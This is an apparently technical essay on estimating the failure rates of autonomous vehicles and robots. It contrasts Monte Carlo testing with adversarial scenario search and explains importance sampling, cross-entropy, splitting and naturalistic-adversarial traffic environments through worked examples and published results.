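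The tester can bound μ if they know which scenarios the search has ruled out. *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification* (2018) notes that a finite number of simulations can cover infinitely many scenarios if each run comes with a sound estimate of its safety margin. For the walking robot, suppose the tester knows that if it survives one push, it will survive every weaker push from the same side. If the robot stays up at −3.4 and 3.9, it will also stay up for every push in between. The failure rate is then at most the probability of a push outside that range, about 0.000385. Monte Carlo testing would need about 7,800 runs without a fall to support the same bound, and only at 95% confidence.

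Real systems often break this assumption. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots and found that most could pass a harder test but fail an easier one. Similarly, the two-legged robot described earlier fell only at the middle of three speeds.

Without a known safety margin, testers can measure how thoroughly a search has explored the possible scenarios. Corso and colleagues describe one such measure, the size of the largest region containing no tested scenario, but it doesn't show whether the system would fail in that region. Other researchers measure the share of dangerous scenarios that a search finds. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) reports finding 84% of the safety-critical scenarios for Baidu's Apollo driving software. Testers can calculate this percentage only if they know the total number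 of critical scenarios.

Pedrielli and colleagues try to estimate what a search has missed. Their algorithm divides the range of scenarios into smaller regions and fits a statistical model of the safety score in each. It classifies a region as safe or failing when the model's prediction is certain enough, and otherwise divides it further. The algorithm also estimates what fraction of the whole range fails, but this estimate is reliable only if the statistical models fit the system. Even a perfect estimate of that fraction would not be μ. For example, if the permitted pushes run from −6 to 6, the walking robot falls in 37.5% of that range, but the pushes that make it fall have a total probability of only about 0.026% under p.

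## Why the two tests report different numbers

The walking robot's two figures, 37.5% and 0.026%, differ because the first weights every push between −6 and 6 equally, while the second weights each push by its nominal probability.

Every scenario test involves a choice of weights like this. If a tester draws scenarios from some distribution r, the share of failed runs approaches:

μᵣ = ∫ 1[x fails] r(x) dx

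This is the formula for the failure rate μ with r in place of the nominal distribution p. The term 1[x fails] depends only on the robot, so it stays the same from one test to another. Changing r alone can move the result anywhere between 0 and 100%:

| How the tester chooses pushes | Share of runs that end in a fall |
|---|---|
| From the nominal distribution | 0.026% |
| Uniformly from −5 to 5 | 25% |
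| Uniformly from −6 to 6 | 37.5% |
| Always 4.5 | 100% |
| Always 3 | 0% |

More runs do not remove the difference, because they only bring the estimate closer to μᵣ. With pushes drawn uniformly from −5 to 5, μᵣ is almost 950 times the failure rate in use.

The two rates can match by accident, because they are equal whenever r and p give the failing scenarios the same total probability. Suppose a tester pushes at 4.5 in 0.0264% of runs and doesn't push at all in the rest. The result is right for the walking robot, but a robot that falls only when pushed from the right would never fall in this test. To get the right rate for every possible system, the tester would have to draw from p itself. If r gave some group of scenarios a different probability from p, a system that failed in exactly those scenarios would get the wrong rate. The tester could instead draw from r and correct the count afterwards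 with importance weights.

The gap also varies from system to system. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares two driving programs in simulated towns, first among ordinary traffic and then among vehicles trained to attack. In one town, attacking traffic raised the collision rate from 1% to 17% for a standard autopilot and from 34% to 81% for a program trained by reinforcement learning. The autopilot was safer in both tests, but the ratio between the two programs' collision rates fell from 34 to about 5.

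### How a ranking can reverse

A second robot that falls only for pushes between 2.5 and 3 would fall in 5% of runs if the tester drew pushes uniformly from −5 to 5. That is a fifth of the walking robot's 25%. In use, the second robot's failure rate would be about 0.0049, or 18 times the walking robot's. Its weak range is narrow, but pushes of that strength are much more common than pushes beyond 3.5.

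The same test can also give the same result for robots whose failure rates in use differ. The improved walking robot described earlier, which falls only when a push is above 5 or below −4.5, would also fall in 5% of the uniform pushes, but its failure rate in use is about 1,300 times lower than the second robot's.

The two tests can rank a pair of systems in opposite orders only if each system fails in some scenarios that the other survives. The improved robot survives every push that the original survives, so no choice of pushes can make it look worse. The aircraft warning systems ACAS X and TCAS each failed in some encounters that the other handled safely, so worst-case and Monte Carlo testing could have disagreed about which was safer.

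A robot can survive a strong push but fall under a weaker one. *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* reports an example from simulations of Cassie, a two-legged robot. Weng and colleagues pushed its body for one second, let go for one second, and repeated this for up to ten seconds. When Cassie was slowing down at 0.2 metres per second under a controller trained by reinforcement learning, it stayed up under sideways pushes of 20 newtons but fell under pushes of 10 newtons. The researchers describe such cases as rare among good controllers.

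A second controller, trained by an evolutionary method, had different weak spots. A search that starts with certain pushes from behind would find falls faster with the first controller, while one that starts with certain pushes from the front would find them faster with the second. A tester could therefore make either controller look better by using only one of these groups of pushes.

*One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares a new driving planner, the program that chooses a car's path, with an older one in 25 simulated scenes. On a standard driving score, where higher is better, the new planner scored 84.65 and the older one 80.49 in the ordinary scenes. With an added vehicle that cut in and braked, the older planner did better, scoring 67.29 to the new one's 53.96. It reacted earlier and braked harder.

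This is weak evidence about which planner is safer. The researchers chose the scenes by hand, which they acknowledge may have introduced bias. The driving score also combines safety with other qualities, and the planners differed much less in their at-fault collision rates, which rose from 4% for both to 26% for the new planner and 23% for the older one. On larger standard test sets, neither planner was clearly better.

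The attacking vehicle in that study also responded to the car, so the two planners did not face identical scenarios. This is a general problem with reactive opponents, because each system's driving affects what the opponent does next. Two systems can therefore face different distributions of scenarios under the same testing policy.

Planners' rankings can change between tests even when no attacker chooses the scenarios. In *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025), the planner TF++ scored 97.5 on one set of routes, and the planner CaRL scored 82.2. On a different set, TF++ scored 4.6 and CaRL 80.0. Choosing a set of routes means choosing a distribution, even if nobody selected the routes to cause crashes.

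### What makes one test more aggressive than another

Testers often treat the test that causes more failures as the more aggressive one. Weng and colleagues examined this idea by simulating a three-lane road with one vehicle ahead of the tested car. They tried five testing policies for the lead vehicle and two tested cars, one that could only brake and one that could also change lanes. Each result below comes from 1,000 runs, with starting positions and speeds drawn uniformly.

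| What the vehicle ahead does | Collisions, car that only brakes | Collisions, car that can change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lane and speed | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| Brakes to a stop | 9.0% | 5.1% |
| Brakes to a stop, after cutting in if it starts in another lane | 17.8% | 16.4% |
| Predicts the car's path and stays close to it | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| Follows a neural network trained to cause rear-end collisions | 41.0% | 40.7% |

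Each car's collision rate varies roughly eightfold to tenfold depending on the opponent. When the opponent simply brakes, the car that can change lanes collides clearly less often than the other. The trained opponent causes far more collisions, but at almost the same rate for both cars. One likely reason is that this opponent could also change lanes and often moved back into the car's path.

The trained opponent also missed crashes that the milder cut-in policy caused. In one run, the vehicle ahead started in the next lane, 10 metres in front of the car that could change lanes. The vehicle was travelling at 20 metres per second and the car at 5. The cut-in policy waited there, then moved across and braked at the right moment to cause a collision. The trained opponent moved across and braked too early, and the car stopped safely behind it.

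For the car that could change lanes, 7% of the starting states examined were safe against the trained opponent but unsafe against the cut-in policy, and 31.5% were the reverse. A car that passes the test with the highest collision rate may therefore still crash in a test with a lower rate.

Weng and colleagues propose a definition of aggressiveness that rules this out. For each testing policy, they estimate the almost safe set Φ, which contains the starting states from which the car very rarely gets into danger. Policy 1 is more aggressive than policy 2 if:

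Φ₁ ⊂ Φ₂

For policy 1 to be more aggressive than policy 2, every state that is safe against policy 1 must also be safe against policy 2, and some additional states must be safe against policy 2. A car that passes the more aggressive test from a given state will also pass the milder test from that state, apart from the small error that the word "almost" allows. If both tests use the same starting states, the more aggressive policy will normally have the higher failure rate, but a higher failure rate alone does not show that a policy is more aggressive.

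By this definition, braking was more aggressive than keeping a steady speed, and the cut-in policy was more aggressive than braking. The cut-in, predicting and trained opponents could not be ranked against each other, because each exposed some unsafe states that the others missed. A tester would have to use all three to find all the unsafe states.

The definition can also rank tests in the same order as their failure rates. In another Cassie experiment, the researchers compared two sets of pushes covering different combinations of forwards, backwards and sideways force. For each run, they picked one of the two controllers at random. Over 1,000 randomly drawn runs, one set made the robot fall in 17% of runs and the other in 10%. When the researchers compared safe states, they found that the set with the 17% rate was at least as aggressive as the other. They could not have ranked the sets by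 the strength of the pushes, since each set was stronger in some directions.

Comparing tests in this way takes many runs. With an allowed error of 1%, the Cassie comparison needed 917 runs after the researchers had mapped the safe states for the first set of pushes. Mapping the safe states completely for the second set would have taken 3,061. The result also applies only to the systems compared, here two controllers for one robot. A third controller might have a weakness that reverses the order.

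### Whether hard scenarios are hard for every system

Weng and colleagues go further and prove what they call an impossibility theorem for safety testing. It applies to testers who choose from the same scenarios but run them in a different order or with different frequencies. Averaged over all conceivable systems, every such tester has the same chance of seeing any particular sequence of results:

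Σ P(g | f, m, T₁) = Σ P(g | f, m, T₂)

Here g is a sequence of results from m runs, T₁ and T₂ are two ways of choosing scenarios, and the sums run over every conceivable system f. The proof adapts the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. The proof assumes that testers never repeat a run. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that the original theorems exclude repeats because returning to a point already known to be good could make a method look better than it is.

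A small case shows how the theorem works. Suppose there are only two scenarios, a hard push and a gentle push, and a robot either falls or stays up in each. This allows four kinds of robot:

| Robot | Runs to first fall, starting with the hard push | Runs to first fall, starting with the gentle push |
|---|---|---|
| Never falls | no fall | no fall |
| Falls only at the hard push | 1 | 2 |
| Falls only at the gentle push | 2 | 1 |
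| Falls at both | 1 | 1 |

The first run finds a fall in two of the four robots whether testing starts with the hard push or the gentle one. For the three robots that fall at one or both pushes, either order takes an average of 4/3 runs to find a fall. Starting with the hard push has no advantage because the robots are weighted equally, even though a robot that falls only at the hard push is more plausible than one that falls only at the gentle push.

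Learning from earlier runs doesn't help either. Among the robots that fall at the hard push, half stay up at the gentle one, so the first result gives no information about the second. This holds for any number of scenarios. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes the equivalent point about learning from data. If all functions are equally likely at the start, those that fit the observations remain equally likely, whatever they predict for new cases.

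The theorem therefore depends on the assumption that all conceivable systems are equally likely. Suppose instead that 60% of robots never fall, 30% fall only at the hard push, 2% fall only at the gentle push and 8% fall at both. Starting with the hard push finds a fall on the first run for 38% of robots, compared with 10% when starting with the gentle push.

In this example, the two orders tie only if the robots that fall at just one push are evenly divided between the two kinds. The shares of robots that never fall or always fall make no difference. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) gives the general condition. Search methods perform equally on average if and only if any two problems that differ only in which scenarios produce which results are equally likely. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* shows that a distribution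 chosen at random would meet this condition with probability zero.

That does not prove that testing should start with hard scenarios. A distribution of systems could be uneven in the other direction, with more robots that fall only at gentle pushes. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) recounts that David Wolpert, who developed the original theorems, defended them this way, arguing that as many distributions favour one method as the other. The paper objects that this again treats all distributions alike, and questions whether there is any reason to assume a distribution at this level.

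For robots and vehicles, physics provides evidence about which systems are likely. Weng and colleagues point out that a car cannot accelerate at whatever rate its driver wants or move freely sideways, and that it normally stays still after braking to a stop. They accept that their theorem does not hold across the full range of states in their own vehicle tests, but they think it might hold in part of that range.

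The equal-likelihood assumption also implies that most systems are very unreliable. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) notes that the assumption puts most of the weight on functions that are nearly random. With 20 scenarios, for example, there are 1,048,576 possible patterns of passes and failures, and only 21 of them contain fewer than two failures. Hardly any systems with these patterns would be worth testing for rare failures. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects more simply that, on the same assumption, a sky that had been blue for 1,000 years would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

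The theorem is therefore a poor reason to give up worst-case testing of real vehicles. Worst-case searches have found crashes after Monte Carlo testing had found none, which is evidence that the method can work. But the theorem does support a narrower warning that scenarios that are hard for one system may be easy for another. This happened with two controllers on the same robot, Cassie. Weng and colleagues raise the same concern about testing automated cars mainly in situations where human drivers tend to crash.

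The theorem does not contradict the claim that Monte Carlo testing is unbiased. A Monte Carlo estimate is unbiased for each system separately, whereas the theorem compares averages over all conceivable systems. Two tests can agree on that average and still disagree about the system being tested. Suppose 1% of pushes in use are hard and the rest are gentle. The true failure rates of the four robots, in the order of the table, are then 0, 1%, 99% and 100%. A tester who always used the hard push would report 0, 100%, 0 and 100%. Both lists average 50%, but the tester would be badly wrong about the second and third robots.

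### Crashes that no driver could have avoided

Everything so far assumes that both testers count the same events as failures. But worst-case tests produce many crashes that no driver could have avoided, which a tester may choose not to count as failures. Excluding them changes the indicator 1[x fails] rather than the distribution, and can affect the two tests very differently.

Suppose that no robot the size of the walking robot could withstand a push stronger than 4.5 from either side, and that the tester counts only avoidable falls. The Monte Carlo rate drops only from 0.0264% to 0.0258%, because such strong pushes are rare. With pushes drawn uniformly from −5 to 5, the rate drops from 25% to 15%. If every push were 4.6, the rate would drop from 100% to zero. The uniform test's 15% is still about 580 times the true rate of avoidable falls, so excluding unavoidable falls does not correct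 for using the wrong distribution.

In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) decide which crashes count by replaying each one with a model of a careful and competent human driver controlling the tested car's speed. The attacking vehicle repeats the same movements. The main driver model comes from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping and includes a reaction delay. If the model avoids the collision, the researchers attribute the original crash to the driving software.

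They applied this rule to crashes from four scenario generators, including their own, CARS, which rewards an attacking vehicle for approaching steadily before impact. They also measured how often the attacking vehicle moved in physically implausible ways, such as accelerating or turning too sharply.

| Generator | Crashes attributed to the driving software | Time steps with implausible movement |
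|---|---|---|
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |

If CARS and STRIVE each produced 100 crashes, their crash counts would be equal, but about 89 of the crashes from CARS and only 7 of those from STRIVE would be evidence of a fault in the software.

The result depends on the model driver. For the CARS crashes, the attributed share was 79.7% with a Japanese model of a careful driver and 97.1% with a model based on safe following distances. All three models avoided the same 73.8% of the crashes, and 2.2% were avoided by none of them. The models can only brake, so the method may classify a crash as unavoidable when a driver could have avoided it by steering. This limitation matters more where vehicles cross or merge. On recordings from German roundabouts, the share attributed under the main model fell to 57.5%.

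*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses a simpler rule in a search where language models write highway scenarios. It counts a crash as avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to one side or enough distance ahead to stop. The paper sets these thresholds itself and describes the rule as a rough indicator.

Reducing the tested car's speed setting from 60 to 48 miles per hour barely changed the collision rate, which went from 91.1% to 90.5%. But the share of collisions that the rule classed as avoidable rose from 40% to 80%, so the number of avoidable crashes per 100 runs went from about 37 to 73. According to the paper's formula, the slower car needs about 37 metres to stop instead of 57, so a crash qualifies as avoidable more easily. A tester who counted only avoidable crashes would conclude that the slower car failed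 about twice as often, while one who counted every crash would see almost no change.

A more permissive rule counts a crash as avoidable if any safe response existed. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require a path that starts after a reaction delay, stays on the road and avoids every collision except being struck from behind. The delay, 0.6 seconds in their braking example, begins when the other vehicle's attack becomes visible. Their program finds this path using full knowledge of the attacker's future moves, which no driver has, so they also check whether a fixed braking response would have worked.

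Even with these checks, learned planners failed more often in the generated scenarios than in the original scenes used to create them. Unavoidable crashes therefore cannot explain all the extra failures in a worst-case test.

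## Reweighting hard scenarios to recover the failure rate

A tester who draws too many hard scenarios can still get the right failure rate by giving failures in those scenarios less weight. If a test includes a particular hard push 1,000 times more often than real use would, each fall at that push should count as a thousandth of a fall. Importance sampling applies this correction to each scenario.

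The tester draws scenarios from a proposal distribution q, which favours dangerous ones. The correction follows from the definition of μ, after multiplying and dividing by q(x):

μ = ∫ 1[x fails] p(x) dx = ∫ 1[x fails] [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from q, in which each failure counts as p(x)/q(x). This ratio is the importance weight, w(x). After n runs, the estimate is:

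μ̂ = [Z₁w(x₁) + Z₂w(x₂) + … + Zₙw(xₙ)] / n

As before, Zᵢ is 1 if run i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. If q equals p, every weight is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary Monte Carlo estimate.

For the walking robot, let q be an equal mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, one centred on 4 and the other on −3.5. About half of the pushes drawn from q make the robot fall, so the uncorrected failure rate is about 50%. But a fall caused by a push of 4.5 has a weight of only 0.000091, and one caused by a push of −4 has a weight of 0.00076. The weighted average approaches 0.000264, the same rate as in Monte Carlo testing.

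It also gets there much sooner. The variance of the estimate is:

Var(μ̂) = (1/n) [∫ 1[x fails] p(x)²/q(x) dx − μ²]

For this mixture, the integral is 5.46 × 10⁻⁷ and μ² is 0.70 × 10⁻⁷, so the relative standard error is 2.61/√n. This error drops to 10% after about 680 runs, while Monte Carlo testing needs 378,000. The reduction is larger for safer systems. Testing the improved robot, which falls at values above 5 or below −4.5, to the same precision takes about 940 runs with normals centred on those limits, compared with 27 million Monte Carlo runs.

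### Conditions for agreement with Monte Carlo

Each scenario's weight is p/q, so the tester has to know both. A researcher who picks scenarios by hand doesn't know q and so can't reweight the results. An error in p affects both importance sampling and Monte Carlo testing, so the two can agree on a wrong failure rate.

The proposal must also be able to produce every failure that could occur in use. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) states this condition as q(x) > 0 wherever x fails and p(x) > 0. A deterministic worst-case policy violates it. If the tester always pushes with a strength of 5, q gives every other push a probability of zero, and reweighting the falls at 5 cannot reveal whether the robot would also fall at 4.2 or −3.6. A reactive opponent that always takes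 the action it rates most dangerous has the same problem, because it never tries the alternatives.

Random testing can also break the condition. If the tester draws pushes uniformly from −5 to 5, the tests never include a stronger push, and the reweighted estimate for the walking robot is about 0.2% too low, which hardly matters. For the improved robot, a larger share of the failure rate comes from pushes outside that range, so the estimate would stay about 16% too low however many runs the tester added.

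Finally, the weighted results need a finite variance. Suppose the tester narrows the two normals in the mixture to a standard deviation of 0.5. Every push remains possible, but q now shrinks faster than p for very strong pushes, so the weights grow without limit and the variance is infinite. Such pushes are too rare to matter in practice here, but in scenarios with many variables, the same mismatch can let a few runs with huge weights determine the whole estimate.

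A common safeguard is to draw some scenarios from p itself. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, do this so that their method cannot permanently miss a failure region. If a share η of the proposal q comes from p, then q is at least ηp everywhere, so no weight can exceed 1/η. Making 10% of the walking robot's mixture ordinary pushes raises the number of runs needed from about 680 to 770. Even with this safeguard, a proposal that rarely samples a failure mode can still need an enormous number of runs.

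### The best possible proposal

The variance formula also shows which proposal would be best. It is zero if q is p*(x) = 1[x fails] p(x) / μ, the distribution of failures that the diffusion model described earlier aims to reproduce. Every weight is then p(x)/p*(x) = μ, so a single run gives the exact failure rate. The tester can't build this proposal directly, because its formula contains μ and requires knowing in advance which scenarios fail. O'Kelly and colleagues call the scheme "de facto impossible" for this reason. It is still useful as a target, and proposals that resemble it more closely need fewer runs:

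| How the tester draws pushes | Runs that end in a fall | Runs for a relative standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| From the nominal distribution | 0.026% | 378,000 |
| Uniformly from −5 to 5 | 25% | about 1,400 |
| Half around 4, half around −3.5 | 50% | about 680 |
| 12% around 4, 88% around −3.5 | 50% | about 400 |
| From p* | 100% | 1 |

The third and fourth proposals cause the same number of falls, but the fourth splits them between left and right as real use would. So the number of failures a test produces is a poor measure of how well it estimates μ.

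Importance sampling requires the tester to calculate how probable each sample was under q, so samples like the diffusion model's are not enough on their own.

### Learning a proposal from the most dangerous runs

The walking robot's proposal was easy to choose because the limits were known. With a black box, the tester has to learn a proposal from test runs. The cross-entropy method does this in rounds:

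1. The tester chooses a family of distributions, such as normals with adjustable means, and starts with a member close to p.
2. The tester draws scenarios from the current proposal, runs them and ranks them by a safety score.
3. The most dangerous share, often between 1% and 20%, becomes the training set. Each scenario in it gets the weight p/q.
4. The tester refits the proposal to these weighted scenarios.
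5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, with a stricter threshold each time, until the threshold reaches actual failure.
6. The tester draws a fresh sample from a learned proposal and uses it to estimate μ.

The weights in step 3 keep the proposal from drifting towards failures that are spectacular but very unlikely. The method is named after the quantity it minimises, which measures how poorly the proposal matches the distribution of failures. The chosen family of distributions limits how close the match can be. For example, a single normal distribution cannot cover two separate failure modes without also covering the safe pushes between them.

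O'Kelly and colleagues used the method on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of a California motorway, with five other vehicles around the tested car. Of the about 500 variables in each scenario, 404 were weights in the neural network that controlled the other drivers, and the rest set starting positions, directions and speeds. To keep the importance weights stable, they let the mean of each network weight move by at most 0.01. In scenarios drawn from the learned proposal, the other vehicles boxed the tested car in, and those behind it were 20% faster.

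They tested one driving program that relied mainly on lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, and another that used camera images. The table gives the number of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors. For the lidar program, the reweighted estimate comes from 100,000 runs and the Monte Carlo estimate from 1.3 million. For the camera program, each estimate comes from 50,000 runs.

| Program and time-to-collision threshold | Reweighted estimate | Monte Carlo estimate |
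|---|---|---|
| Lidar, 0.14 seconds | 20 ± 9 | 12 ± 3 |
| Lidar, 0.15 seconds | 66 ± 15 | 81 ± 8 |
| Lidar, 0.19 seconds | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,330 ± 32 |
| Lidar, 0.20 seconds | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,860 ± 38 |
| Camera, 0.22 seconds | 59 ± 18 | 113 ± 46 |
| Camera, 0.23 seconds | 130 ± 29 | 206 ± 62 |
| Camera, 0.24 seconds | 190 ± 31 | 432 ± 90 |
| Camera, 0.25 seconds | 452 ± 135 | 675 ± 113 |

The two methods roughly agree, but the reweighted estimate is lower in seven of the eight rows, and in two of those the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. Results at neighbouring thresholds share the same runs, so the seven low estimates are not independent evidence of a problem. Still, importance sampling tends to underestimate the failure rate when the proposal distribution rarely draws the failures with the largest weights, which may have happened here.

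The paper reports that the method speeds up testing by 2 to 20 times, measured by how many more dangerous runs it produced than Monte Carlo sampling. For the lidar program, the variance of the estimate fell by a factor of 2 to 16, depending on the threshold.

Neither figure includes the runs used to learn the proposal. For the lidar program, learning took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, or 500,000 in total. If the researchers had used all 600,000 runs for Monte Carlo testing, the standard error at the strictest threshold would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the reweighted estimate. The method compares better on the camera program. Learning took only 20,000 runs, and at the strictest threshold the reweighted estimate would still have been more precise than Monte Carlo testing with the same total number of runs.

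### Predicting results with a surrogate model

When each run takes a lot of time or compute, a tester can train a faster statistical model to predict which scenarios fail. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* does this with a Gaussian process, a model that gives each prediction with a measure of its uncertainty. In each round, the method chooses one new scenario where the prediction is most uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one drawn from the predicted failures, weighted by p.

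The researchers used the method on a neural network that detects runways in camera images from an approaching aircraft. Each scenario had two variables, the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. The detector failed in 571 of 999 runs, or 57%. The researchers then evaluated the model on a grid of 250,000 points, weighted each point by p, and estimated a failure rate of 0.58%.

This reweighted rate describes the model's predictions rather than the detector's own results, so adding grid points won't correct the estimate if the model's failure boundary is wrong. On three artificial problems with known answers, the estimate was within 1% of the true rate after 999 runs. The paper doesn't check the detector's rate against Monte Carlo testing, although about 17,000 random runs would have measured a rate of 0.58% with a relative standard error of 10%.

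Renganathan and Booth address the model's errors with a correction. They write the failure rate as the sum of two parts:

μ = (failure rate predicted by the model) + (average of actual result minus predicted result)

Importance sampling estimates both averages, which are taken over p. The first needs only the low-compute model, so it can use millions of samples. The second uses real runs and cancels the model's bias.

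The correction can miss the model's errors because it uses the same real runs that train the model. A Gaussian process fitted to noise-free results passes exactly through its training data. The predicted and actual results therefore match on those runs, and the correction is zero even if the model is wrong elsewhere. Keeping some runs out of the training set would avoid this but make the model less accurate.

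The published results are nevertheless good. In one test, a steel shaft could fail by yielding or by twisting too far, depending on five variables. Renganathan and Booth estimated its failure rate in fewer than 100 runs. Their Monte Carlo reference used 500,000 samples, repeated 100 times, and gave a rate of 4.7 in a million. In another test, the five starting points missed three of the four failure regions, but the method had found all four by the 45th run.

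None of their tests involved a vehicle or robot. They acknowledge that Gaussian processes work poorly with many variables and that abrupt changes in behaviour could slow the method. Traffic has both problems, since a scene can contain hundreds of variables and a small change in timing can turn a near miss into a crash.

### Climbing through levels of danger

Splitting methods estimate a small failure rate as a product of larger probabilities, without requiring the tester to choose a family of proposals. Suppose the simulator reports how far each push was from the robot's nearest limit. The tester can first estimate how often a push comes within 2 units of a limit, then how many of those come within 1 unit, and finally how many of those cause a fall:

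μ = 0.0896 × 0.0844 × 0.0350 ≈ 0.000264

Each of these probabilities is large enough to estimate from a modest number of runs. To move from one level to the next, the tester discards the safest scenarios and replaces them with copies of the more dangerous ones. The tester then uses a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo to spread the copies out through small random changes. Each change is accepted or rejected by a rule that keeps the scenarios beyond the current level and in the same relative proportions as under p.

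If each level keeps a tenth of the scenarios, a system that is 100 times safer needs two more levels, while Monte Carlo testing would need 100 times as many runs. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, note that the relative variance of splitting grows in proportion to log(1/μ) instead of 1/μ. Splitting can still miss failures if it starts with too few scenarios or if the random changes are too small to reach a separate failure region.

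Norden and colleagues used splitting to test OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system that had by then driven more than 10 million miles on public roads. They ran its software in a motorway simulation with five other vehicles, varying the weather and the other drivers' behaviour. A run lasted up to 10 seconds and counted as a failure if the time-to-collision dropped below 0.1 seconds. The failure rate was about 1 in 10,000 runs, which the researchers converted to one failure per 1,250 miles.

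About 160,000 Monte Carlo runs served as the reference for checking the splitting estimates. At the strictest threshold, a sample of that size would contain only about 16 failures, so the reference had an error of roughly 25%. For events rarer than 1 in 1,000, splitting had lower variance than Monte Carlo testing with the same number of runs, by up to a factor of 10. Monte Carlo testing was better for more common events.

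The researchers then used the failures to train a normalising flow, a neural network that reshapes simple random noise into new scenarios. The flow gives the exact probability of each scenario it generates, so it can serve as a proposal for importance sampling. The variance of the failure-rate estimate was about 100 times lower than for Monte Carlo testing, even after counting the runs used for splitting.

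The failures occurred when low sun or heavy rain made OpenPilot's vision system uncertain about the vehicle ahead or the lane markings, and the planner did not allow enough for that uncertainty. In one run, the car accelerated into the vehicle in front. The simulation did not include radar, which most cars with OpenPilot had, so the real system might have avoided some of these crashes.

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues) replaces the sharp levels with a gradual penalty on safe scenarios. The penalty increases in stages until almost only failures remain. The method speeds up the search by also using the gradient of the safety score, which is how much the score would change with a small change in each variable. A black box does not provide gradients, so the tester may need a surrogate model to approximate them.

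### Changing only the moments that matter

Importance sampling becomes much harder as the number of variables grows. Suppose each of the walking robot's runs also includes 100 light gusts of wind, all with a standard normal distribution and none strong enough to affect whether the robot falls. If a badly fitted proposal shifts the mean of every gust by 0.3, the weights vary so much that the number of runs needed rises from 680 to about 6.3 million, 17 times as many as Monte Carlo testing needs. If the proposal leaves the gusts' distribution unchanged, they don't increase the number of runs needed, because their part of the weight is always 1.

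In a run with many time steps, the weight is a product. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer write it as:

w = [d(x₁|s₁)/q(x₁|s₁)] × … × [d(x_T|s_T)/q(x_T|s_T)]

Here d is the nominal probability of disturbance x in state s, and q is its probability under the proposal. The probabilities that describe the vehicle and the simulator appear in both p and q, so they cancel, and the tester doesn't need to know how the system under test works. Even a reactive opponent can give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, as long as it chooses at random with known probabilities and never rules out an action that could lead to a failure.

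Delecki and colleagues train a neural network to choose these probabilities from the current state. It can leave a car undisturbed while the road is clear and add sensor noise only as a pedestrian approaches. Training starts with a set of runs and repeatedly draws a candidate replacement for each one from the current proposal. A candidate is more likely to be accepted if it is closer to failure and more probable under p relative to q. The network then learns from the updated set, and the final estimate uses every run generated during training.

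The researchers tested four simulated systems and obtained reference rates from 10 million Monte Carlo runs for each. They then gave every method 10 trials of 50,000 runs. The last three columns show the average size of the error as a share of the reference rate:

| System | Failures per million | Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 19.6 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
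| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 59.0 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 22.3 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 65.9 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

For the pendulum, 10 million runs contain only about 196 failures, so the reference failure rate has a relative standard error of 7%. The new method's 6% error is therefore about the smallest this check could detect. The cross-entropy method did badly there partly because it sampled only one of the pendulum's two failure modes.

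*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to continuous traffic. In its test environment, NADE, nearly all vehicles drive normally nearly all the time. At selected moments, one vehicle becomes more likely to make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Only that vehicle's choices at those moments need weights other than 1. The approach relies on most crashes having few participants, and the paper cites US figures for 2018 in which 91.5% of fatal injuries in motor vehicle crashes involved one or two vehicles.

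The nominal distribution comes from recordings of human drivers in Michigan. Feng and colleagues selected motorway driving at 20 to 40 metres per second on dry roads in daylight, and counted how often drivers chose each action in each situation. Once a second, every simulated vehicle picks one of 33 actions: 31 levels of acceleration or braking, and a lane change to either side. The vehicles choose independently of each other.

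The method chooses which vehicle to make more dangerous by predicting how the tested car will respond. Because the car is a black box, the researchers base these predictions on surrogate models of its driving. A wrong prediction has milder consequences here than in the runway study. It makes the test less efficient, but the crashes still come from the real driving program, and the weights remain correct as long as every relevant natural action keeps a nonzero probability.

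Feng and colleagues tested two driving programs in both NADE and ordinary simulated traffic, which gave them a Monte Carlo check. They report that NADE reached the same accuracy with several orders of magnitude less testing, though one such comparison doesn't show how much the result would vary if repeated.

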